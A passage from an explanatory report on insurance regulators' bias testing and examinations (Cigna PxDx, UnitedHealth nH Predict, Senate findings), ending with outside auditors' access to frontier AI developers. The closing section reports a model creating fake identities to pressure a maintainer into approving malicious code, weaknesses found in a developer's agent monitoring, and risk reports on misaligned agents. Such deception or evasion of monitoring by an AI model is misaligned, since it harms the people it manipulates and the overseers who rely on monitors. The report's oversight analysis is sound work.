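The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because the people placed in the wrong group may not be typical of their own. They live in neighborhoods where their own group is less common, and their finances may resemble their neighbors'. If the insurer approved 62% of the misplaced people from group B and 50% of those from group A, the measured gap would be nearly 12 points. If a few thousand applicants have reported their own race, an examiner can check for this by comparing the estimates with their answers. The estimates are better for comparing groups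 than for deciding who is owed a refund, since a refund list based on them would leave out many people who are owed one.

### Running the test

Using each applicant's estimated race, the insurer would run a logistic regression, which models how the chance of approval depends on several factors at once. Colorado's draft allowed the insurer to control for policy type, amount of insurance, age, gender and tobacco use. The regression would also include separate indicators for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants, comparing each group with White applicants.

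Under the draft, the insurer would then check whether the p-value for each group's gap in approval rates was below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. If it was, the insurer would check whether the gap was at least five percentage points. Only a gap that met both conditions would lead to further testing.

The example of 62% and 53% shows how this works if the control factors make no difference. The standard error of the gap is

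√(0.62 × 0.38 / 9,000 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000) = 0.0166,

or 1.66 percentage points. The 9-point gap is about 5.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries. It is also above five points, so the insurer would have to investigate. If group B had only 50 people and about the same approval rate, the standard error would be 7.1 points, and the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the insurer would pass without further questions, although its applicants in group B fared just as badly.

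The Academy raised this problem for small companies and for fraternal insurers, which sell to members of a society and may receive few applications from some groups. A department could address it by pooling data from similar insurers. If ten insurers each had 50 applicants in group B and the same 9-point gap, the combined gap would be about four standard errors. If all ten bought the same vendor's model, the department would have reason to examine that model next, though the pooled result would not establish that any one insurer had treated applicants unequally.

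In very large samples, by contrast, differences that hardly anyone would call important can be statistically significant. With a million people in each group, approval rates of 62.0% and 61.8% differ by almost three standard errors. Colorado's second screen excludes such small gaps, but it also excludes the four-point gap between approval rates of 97% and 93%, even though the second group is more than twice as likely to be refused.

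The choice of measure also affects how serious a gap looks. Alston & Bird lists several measures that New York's regulator suggests, including the adverse impact ratio, which here is 53% divided by 62%, or 0.85. Another compares the odds of denial in the two groups and gives 1.45, which sounds worse. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, an adverse impact ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this insurer would pass that check and fail Colorado's. An insurer should choose its measure and threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever combination it passes.

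Colorado's draft had a similar two-stage test for the premium per $1,000 of life insurance, but the two stages oddly used different baselines. The insurer would compare each group with White customers to see whether a difference was statistically significant, then with the average for all customers to see whether the difference was at least 5%. Suppose 60% of an insurer's customers are Black and pay $1.06, while the others are White and pay $1.00. Black customers pay 6% more than White customers but only 2.3% more than the average, so the insurer passes. In its 2024 letter, the Academy objected to testing premiums at all, because many things outside a model affect the price of life insurance.

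### Why a gap is not enough

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* allows some gaps in outcomes between groups. The legislature passed it after finding that insurers increasingly rely on outside consumer data and on algorithms that use such data. As Mayer Brown explains the statute, a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group is unfair discrimination only if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer may therefore charge one group more on average if that group's claims cost more.

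Actuaries regard such differences as the normal result of pricing by risk. In the example, suppose the insurer approves 70% of applicants with no history of serious illness and 30% of those with one, whatever their race. If 20% of group A has such a history, the insurer approves 62% of that group. If 42.5% of group B has one, it approves 53%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from the difference in health history. The first test in Colorado's draft did not allow insurers to account for health history, and the Academy asked why.

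Consumer advocates usually reply that explaining a gap does not make it necessary. Consumer Reports praised New York as the first state to say explicitly that insurers must search for less discriminatory models. Suppose an insurer could drop a score based on shopping habits and cut the gap from 9 points to 4 while predicting deaths just as accurately. The insurer would not need the score, even if it is correlated with risk. An advocate could also question the health history itself, since a group with better access to doctors may have more diagnoses on record for the same amount of illness.

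The actuaries are right that a regulator should not treat every gap as a violation. If Colorado did, insurers would have to ignore differences in risk that the law lets them use. But the insurer holds the claims data and the model, so a regulator can reasonably expect it to explain a large gap and show that it looked for a better alternative. An examiner can then check whether the claimed difference in health exists, and whether the model gives it more weight than past claims justify.

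### Changing one input at a time

Under Colorado's draft, an insurer that failed the first tests would have to find the variables responsible. It would fit one regression with all its underwriting variables and a second that also included estimated race. If the coefficient of any outside data source differed between the two, the insurer would have to treat that source as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

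This is a poor test because, as the Academy pointed out, adding a variable to a regression usually changes the other coefficients at least a little. The draft set no minimum, so a change from 0.300 to 0.299 would count. An insurer whose gap came entirely from health could easily fail because of random variation in its data.

In the life insurance example, people with low shopping scores may also be in worse health, so it is hard to tell from past decisions alone which of the two led to a denial. An examiner who can run the model can test the score's effect more directly by rerunning all 10,000 applications with everyone's shopping score set to the same middle value and nothing else changed. If the model now approves 61% of group A and 57% of group B, the gap has fallen from 9 points to 4, so the model's use of the score was responsible for the other 5.

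Changing one input at a time can miss that input's effect. If the model denies anyone who has either a low score or a serious illness, an applicant who has both will still be denied when only one of them is changed. The examiner should therefore also change inputs together. Some combinations make no sense, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of driving experience, and the model's outputs for those are weak evidence of how it treats real customers. Rerunning the current model also can't show what would happen if the insurer removed the score and retrained. The new model might give more weight to ZIP codes and bring back most of the gap.

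The same technique works on models that read text. Suppose an examiner submits each of 500 claim letters twice, changing only the customer's name, from one common in group A to one common in group B. The model makes the same recommendation for both versions in 460 pairs. It recommends denial only under the group B name in 28 pairs, and only under the group A name in 12. If names had no effect, those 40 pairs would split about evenly, and 28 to 12 is 2.5 standard errors from an even split. A comparison of 500 ordinary letters from each group might easily miss this 3.2-point difference in denial rates, because the letters would differ in many other ways. Pairing also helps with small groups, since the examiner can create as many test cases as needed even if the insurer has only 50 real applicants from group B.

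A test like this measures how a name affects the model's recommendation. It doesn't measure the effect of adjusters overruling the model, or bias that enters through the address or the customer's way of writing. To detect these, the examiner still needs the results of real decisions.

### What Colorado, New York and Connecticut require

Colorado has gone furthest toward a fixed statistical test but has not finished it. According to Mayer Brown, the 2021 law covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims management, reimbursement methods and reviews of whether care is necessary, and requires the state to consider how new rules would affect insurers' solvency. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to set up controls for determining whether their outside data and models may discriminate by race, and to fix any discrimination they detect through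 the division's required tests. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) reports that the amended rule took effect in October 2025 and extended annual reporting to private car insurers and health plans, starting in July 2026.

The Colorado Division of Insurance has been slow to define those tests. When life insurers asked how to describe their testing in reports due in December 2024, the division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* acknowledged that no testing rules existed yet. The division reissued its guidance on June 10, 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that life, car and health insurers may omit the description until the division adopts testing standards, but must still follow the rest of the governance rule. Insurers may test voluntarily, but their duty to fix any problems they find depends on standards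 that did not exist as of June.

Even specialists can get this wrong. According to the NAIC minutes of June 1, 2026, Fred Karlinsky of the law firm Greenberg Traurig said that Colorado and New York had implemented bias testing with annual attestations. Nine days later, Colorado confirmed that it had not yet adopted its testing standards.

New York's circular letter of July 2024 relies less on a fixed threshold. As Alston & Bird describes it, an insurer first checks whether its AI or outside data has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, using information it already has or can reasonably infer. If so, the insurer must find a legitimate and lawful explanation or change the system. Even if it finds an explanation, it must look for a less discriminatory method that meets its business needs, and adopt one if it exists. The insurer should do all this before using a system, regularly afterwards,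 and after any important change. It should repeat the search for alternatives at least once a year and keep its analysis for the department.

In the life insurance example, a New York insurer would have to test a model without the shopping score, even after citing the difference in health. This seems a better design than Colorado's draft because it addresses the causes of a gap as well as its size. However, much depends on how hard the insurer looks for an alternative, and the letter covers only underwriting and pricing, not models that deny claims. The letter interprets existing law, and the regulator had set no compliance date when Alston & Bird wrote about it in August 2024.

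Connecticut has relied more on governance. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) largely follows the NAIC's Model Bulletin (Day Pitney, 2024) but also asks for an annual certification. The state may now go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026) reports a proposal that would also require insurers to have ways to stop unauthorized actions by AI.

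| State | Decisions covered | Testing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Insurance practices that use outside consumer data, at life, private car and health insurers | Controls for finding racial discrimination, with statistical standards to follow | Governance rule in force, but no testing standards as of June |
| New York | Underwriting and pricing | Check for disproportionate effects, explain them, and search for a fairer method | Guidance in place since July 2024 |
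| Connecticut | Underwriting and claims, under the proposal | Ongoing testing | Proposed; an annual certification already applies |

If Connecticut adopts its proposal, insurers there would have to test the models that help decide claims, which New York's letter does not cover. Ongoing testing could also catch a fault introduced by a March update months before the next annual certification.

### Harms missing from the results

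A review of decisions misses people who drop out before the insurer makes one. Suppose 1,000 people in group B visit an insurer's website, and its chatbot wrongly tells 300 of them that they don't qualify. The other 700 apply, and the insurer approves 434, or 62%, the same rate as in group A. A disparity test on applications would show no gap, though only 43% of group B's visitors were approved. To find this harm, an examiner would need the chatbot's conversations and the records of abandoned applications, which a standard extract of decisions leaves out.

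Other harms may not appear until years after a decision. If a model wrongly refuses a scan, a patient may learn of a tumor two years later. If the patient has changed insurers by then, the first insurer's data will show only an ordinary denial. In life insurance, an AI system might leave a disclosed illness out of its summary of an application. Nobody may notice until the customer dies and the insurer accuses the family of hiding the illness. By then the insurer may have replaced the model and deleted its logs. A department could follow a group of denied patients for several years, but the results would come too late to protect the first people affected. For slow harms, testing models before release and reading files soon after a decision are more useful.

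An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 requests for treatment, including 200 from dialysis patients in rural areas, and normally approves 90% of requests both from these patients and from everyone else. After an update, its model approves only 40% of the rural dialysis requests. The overall approval rate falls from 90% to 89.5%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation, but 100 more patients go without approval. A disparity test can also miss errors that affect every group equally. If a model wrongly denies 30% of valid claims in every racial group, the test may find no difference between them.

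Breaking the data into smaller groups helps, but it also produces false alarms. An examiner who compares 200 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about ten apparent differences even if the model treats everyone alike. Before accusing the insurer, the examiner should check whether a difference persists in the next quarter's data and read some of the files behind it.

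## What examinations and investigations have found so far

Journalists first exposed the two best-known disputes over software that helps US health insurers refuse to pay. One concerns Cigna's bulk denials of inexpensive tests, and the other concerns UnitedHealth's use of a model that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. Examiners could have found the Cigna problem with a simple count. It is still unclear how much the model affected UnitedHealth's denials, even though reporters, Senate staff and patients' lawyers have all obtained internal documents.

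### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), listed tests and procedures along with the illnesses for which Cigna would cover each one. If a doctor billed for a test with a diagnosis that wasn't listed for it, the software flagged the claim for denial. A Cigna doctor then signed the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

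The news organization ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing that many at five minutes each would have taken about five years of full-time work.

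The reporters had internal presentations, a spreadsheet of cases handled by each doctor, and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told them on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials. Cigna called this kind of description "incorrect" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, but it didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. The evidence for bulk signing is strong, but there is much less evidence about how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and nobody outside the company has published a medical review of a sample of the denials.

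Cigna's documents also help explain why it denied claims this way. In 2014, it estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead it to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It then added the test. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, Cigna would have lost money by having a doctor review each of these claims properly. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

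Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of those who did. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The reviewer had van Terheyden's medical record but no reason to know that the first Cigna doctor had signed about 60,000 denials in one month.

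An examiner reading a sample of files could easily have missed this too, since each denial had a doctor's signature. A count of denials per doctor would have been far more revealing. A doctor who denies 60,000 claims in a month, working 160 hours and doing nothing else, has 9.6 seconds for each. An examiner can calculate this from just the date of each decision and the name of the person who made it, without any knowledge of machine learning.

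The NAIC's new questions about AI might not have revealed PxDx. A fixed list of permitted combinations may not count as AI, so an insurer could leave it out of its inventory of models. An insurer could also truthfully report that a doctor signed every denial. To find similar systems, examiners should ask every insurer for the number of decisions per reviewer, including insurers that say they use no AI.

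ProPublica mentions no earlier examination of PxDx. Maryland's insurance department told ProPublica's reporters that the system, as they described it, raised "some red flags", and that doctors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they rubber-stamped the software's output. The department did not say that Cigna had broken the law. ProPublica reported that a House committee chair then wrote to Cigna, expressing concern that policyholders were paying for care their insurance should cover.

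Patients filed a class action against Cigna on July 24, 2023 (case list in Albarazi, 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*). Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

### What UnitedHealth's nH Predict does

Medicare Advantage insurers pay for post-acute care, which helps patients recover after they leave the hospital, much of it in skilled nursing facilities. In 2022, an average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An insurer can therefore save a great deal by refusing a stay or ending it early.

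The nH Predict model estimates how long a patient will need to stay. According to Potter, a critic of the industry, it belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, and compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. The health news site STAT first reported on the model in March 2023. Citing STAT, Potter writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the model's projection, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Such a target would leave little room for clinical judgment, even if it applied to an average over many patients.

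UnitedHealth Group's lawyers describe a much more limited tool in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). They say nH Predict helps staff plan for a patient's discharge and doesn't decide coverage. They also say that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who decide using Medicare's criteria and don't rely on the model.

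The company also says that coordinators use the model to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. This could affect coverage even if the doctors never see a projection. Suppose reviewers wrongly end coverage in 10% of reviews. If the errors are independent, a patient who is reviewed three times has a 27% chance of wrongly losing coverage. A tool that leads to earlier or more frequent reviews can therefore increase wrongful denials even if it never recommends a denial.

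This also makes the model's influence hard to measure. If coverage often ends on the projected day, the doctors may be following the projection, or they may be deciding independently on a day that the projection helped to choose. An examiner could have other doctors review a random sample of these cases without seeing the projection. If those doctors would have continued coverage much more often than the company's doctors did, the examiner could then compare cases in which coordinators followed the model's suggested date with cases in which they chose another.

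### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Families of patients sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs attribute the end of his coverage to nH Predict. The company disputes this, and no court has decided who is right.

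Potter explains that the "90% error rate" often cited for the model in news stories and social media posts comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The figure isn't an error rate for the model because it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal.

The court dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but it allowed two contract claims to proceed. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Either side could win without the court deciding whether the denials were medically correct.

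In its March 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over records, including documents on the model's design, its expected savings, its oversight by an internal AI review board, and the performance evaluations of care coordinators. The records must go back to January 2017, before the company used the model, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed. The company doesn't have to provide the model's source code, rules or data, because the judge didn't consider them relevant to the claim that the company broke a promise about who makes decisions.

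An insurance examiner would not face that limit, because a department can ask whether a claims decision was lawful as well as whether it matched a contract. The plaintiffs still have considerable access, though. By February 2026, UnitedHealth Group had produced nearly 55,000 pages and agreed to supply data on the affected claims and a sample of patients' administrative records. The performance evaluations could be the most useful evidence, since they might confirm or refute the reported 1% target.

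What regulators knew has also become an issue in the case. In August 2026, the company asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that if the company had raised this defense earlier, they would have investigated what it disclosed to state and federal agencies and whether anyone there reviewed it. They cited a case in which the doctrine did not apply because the insurer had never disclosed the practice. An agency's records of what it asked an insurer about a model could therefore matter years later in a lawsuit to which the agency isn't a party.

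The case is still at an early stage. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set a new September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### What the Senate subcommittee learned from internal documents

The Senate staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The documents included committee minutes, training materials, emails and counts of requests for prior authorization from 2019 to 2022. In describing their methods, the staff don't mention testing any model or having doctors review a sample of denials. They therefore had good evidence of what the companies intended and how denial rates changed, but less evidence of what caused the changes.

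The table gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates from the report. The last column is calculated from those rates and the number of requests.

| Type of request | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 | Additional denials in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% | About 31,300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 71.4% | About 18,100 |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% | About 2,800 |
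| All three types of post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% | About 52,300 |
| All prior authorization requests | 7.3% | 7.6% | Not calculated |

UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate barely changed while its denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled. The agency that runs Medicare collected only the overall figures, so it could not have detected the increase from those. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found it by asking for the same figures by type of facility, which any examiner could do.

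UnitedHealth Group says it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered the court no evidence that it does. Those two types of facility account for about 40% of the additional denials. If the company's account is correct, something else must have raised denials there, and it may have contributed to the increase at skilled nursing facilities too.

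The sources also conflict on when naviHealth started this work. The Senate report links the increase to naviHealth taking over the work and calls 2022 the first full year after the change. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began providing some of these services in July 2019. Both may be true if naviHealth took on more of the work in 2021, but a before-and-after comparison depends on knowing which decisions it took over, and when. An examiner would need monthly denial rates for each type of decision. The Senate figures cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit is largely about insurers ending stays that had already begun.

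One document in the Senate report appears to show a denial that closely matched a projection. The model projected 16.6 days of care for a patient admitted in June 2019, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied coverage on day 17. This is suggestive, but it is one case, and it predates July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it started using the model, so the patient may well have had a different insurer.

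The strongest evidence about software at UnitedHealthcare concerns another tool, the HCE Auto Authorization Model. It separated requests the company could approve automatically from those that needed a human reviewer. In tests described in minutes from April 2021, the model led to faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. A company committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

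The company's explanation could be right, since a good tool might help a nurse find an important line in a long record. An examiner could check by requesting the test cases in which using the model changed an approval to a denial, and having independent doctors read 100 of them. If the doctors agreed with 90 of the denials, the model was mostly finding real evidence, but if they agreed with only 40, it was leading reviewers to reject valid requests. The minutes alone can't settle this, but an examiner could use them to identify which files to request.

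In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. An employee described the aim as making the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal. The Senate staff suspected that the company might focus on denials likely to be appealed and leave other wrongful denials in place. The emails don't show that UnitedHealthcare ever built this system. An insurer that did build one could improve its record on appeals while still denying valid requests from patients unlikely to appeal.

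### Two different patterns at CVS and Humana

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care rose only slightly, from about 24% in 2019 to 26% in 2022. But the number of post-acute requests for which the company required prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by about 40%. So the number of denials rose by about 70%. An examiner who checked only the denial rate would have missed most of this increase.

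The documents also show goals that an examiner couldn't have learned about by testing CVS's software. CVS built a model to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital and other inpatient admissions, tested it, and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In 2021, CVS deployed an AI program to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected the program to save about $4 million a year, then projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. An examiner who knew that an insurer had rejected a model for approving too much would have good reason to examine its replacement, although none of this proves that the denials were wrong.

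Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions in which the company taught reviewers how to justify denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests, so training may have caused an increase that an outsider would have blamed on an algorithm. However, Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, and its denial rate in 2019 was already 57.3%, only about four percentage points below the 2022 rate.

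### What Medicare's auditors had already found

State insurance examiners have little authority over coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so their failure to detect these practices is weak evidence about their methods. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) audits these insurers. In 2015, long before the Senate inquiry, its auditors cited clinically inappropriate denials in 56% of the insurer contracts they audited.

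The audits didn't stop the problem. One reason may be that the criteria for post-acute care, such as whether a patient's illness is "complex enough" for further hospital care, are open to interpretation. Auditors often need a doctor to judge such cases. In 2024, CMS introduced additional audits in which doctors review denials, but the Senate staff could not tell how many cases those doctors would read.

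The staff recommended that CMS collect denial rates for each type of service and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. CMS had earlier declined to require such data because the volume "could be overwhelming", but in August 2024 it proposed collecting them. The proposal would let CMS routinely make the most useful comparison in the Senate report. After the Senate report, senators from both parties again demanded records from the three companies in an undated press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. They cited newer reports by the health department's inspector general.

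### How the problems came to light

The table compares these cases with two software faults that reviewers found by reading files, one in Oregon's examination of Aetna and one in the inspector general's 2022 study.

| Route | Problem | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism, with former employees as sources | Cigna's bulk denials | Internal spreadsheets, presentations and interviews | A congressional letter and a class action, still unresolved in September 2026 |
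| Journalism, then a lawsuit | UnitedHealth's alleged use of nH Predict in place of doctors | Leaked documents, then court-ordered disclosure | Contract claims still pending |
| Legislature | Rising denials of post-acute care at UnitedHealthcare | Internal documents and yearly data | Recommendations to CMS |
| State examination | Aetna's software rejected valid contraceptive refills | Claim files and the insurer's answers | Published findings of violations |
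| Federal file review | An insurer's software chose the wrong provider number | Claim files and the insurer's explanation | The insurer paid the claim and reported 163 others that might be affected |
| Patient's appeal | One PxDx denial | The patient's medical record | Cigna paid $350 |

In this small group, file reviewers found narrow faults that produced a recognizable error in each file. Journalists and Senate staff found company-wide practices, mainly because they had documents about many decisions at once. Examiners could use both approaches because they can demand the same kinds of documents. For example, they could request the minutes of the committee that approved the software after finding a suspicious denial, or read the minutes first to decide which denials to sample.

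The routes also overlap. ProPublica relied on former employees, two of whom feared breaking confidentiality agreements. The Senate inquiry into Medicare Advantage began two months after STAT's first article on nH Predict, and the court later cited the Senate report when it ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents. The journalism, the inquiry and the lawsuit are not three independent discoveries. If nobody had spoken to reporters, the investigations that followed might have started much later or not at all.

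No one can calculate from these cases how often examinations succeed, because departments keep their working papers confidential. If a department discovered that a model was denying valid claims and persuaded the insurer to fix it, there might be no public record of the fault or the repair. Examinations that found nothing are also hard to interpret, since outsiders rarely know whether the examiners looked at AI. Journalists, by contrast, publish their successes, and they have good reason to concentrate on the largest companies.

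Some of this hidden record may come out through the courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents from government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims. If any regulator questioned the company about nH Predict before STAT did, the plaintiffs should learn of it, although the public may not. If any regulator secretly examined Cigna's PxDx system before 2022, it evidently did not stop the company from denying claims in bulk. Cigna was still doing so that year, after using the system for more than a decade.

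### Did examiners lack the skills or the staff?

A shortage of experts and staff could also explain why examiners missed these problems. Connecticut's Wanchin Chou has said the industry has far more staff than insurance departments do. The volume of records is also a serious obstacle, because a department with a few examiners can't read hundreds of thousands of pages for every insurer. At one minute a page, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read the 280,000 pages the Senate staff collected.

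This explanation is more convincing for nH Predict than for PxDx. An examiner needs a doctor to judge whether a patient still needed skilled nursing care, and probably a statistician to separate the model's influence from that of the review date. Departments can hire such experts at the insurer's expense, but someone first has to suspect a problem that justifies the cost. An examiner could have detected PxDx with only a spreadsheet and the idea of counting denials per doctor.

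Better training would also have done little to make up for data that regulators chose not to collect. When CMS was writing rules on prior authorization, commenters asked it to make insurers report which software or AI tools they used in each decision and who took part in it. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CMS decided that this wasn't worth the extra effort for insurers. Without that information, even an expert auditor can't identify the denials that involved a model or compare them with the rest.

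## What access outside auditors of frontier AI have today

Insurance examiners have sometimes failed to ask for revealing records, but they had the power to demand them. Few outsiders have similar power over frontier AI developers. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model, while California mainly requires developers to publish and file reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has some of the deepest access because Anthropic agreed to provide it.

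### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 allows the Commission to require a developer to hand over the technical documentation it must keep and any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

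To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or by other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

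An insurance department has much the same combination of powers. But the Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026, and whether it has used either power is unconfirmed. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model used only by the developer's own staff may not be covered, even if it is the company's most capable.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, assess their riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already found safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

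### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

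The law doesn't require an audit or let state employees inspect a model, so a developer could comply by disclosing that no outsider took part. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

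New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's insurers. The department already employs people who know how to demand and check records, but their powers over insurers don't extend to AI developers.

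Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an insurance examination because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028.

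### Government institutes and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under agreements with developers. When the two governments set up these bodies, they did not give them the power to compel developers.

Voluntary testing can still expose serious misbehavior. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities during a test by the UK institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The same site reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has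 patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An insurance department could require such repairs before closing an examination, and then check them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally. (A misaligned agent pursues aims its developer did not intend.) METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports since 2025, and its access has varied considerably.

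| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR received | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Review of October 2025 | Drafts of the risk report with and without redactions, and other internal material | The redacted passages |
| Review of March 2026 | A version of the risk report with five passages missing from the public one, and other evidence | Those passages |
| Review of October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Examples that bore on the quality of Anthropic's monitoring |
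| Assessment of November 2026 | About fifteen interviews and internal data, over eleven weeks | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first two rows come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its March review of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which also drew on METR's own tests of the model.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). Part of the argument rested on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

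### The October 2026 review

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behavior without the company knowing. It also argued that its safeguards, such as automated monitoring of internal use, would probably prevent known or more limited misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

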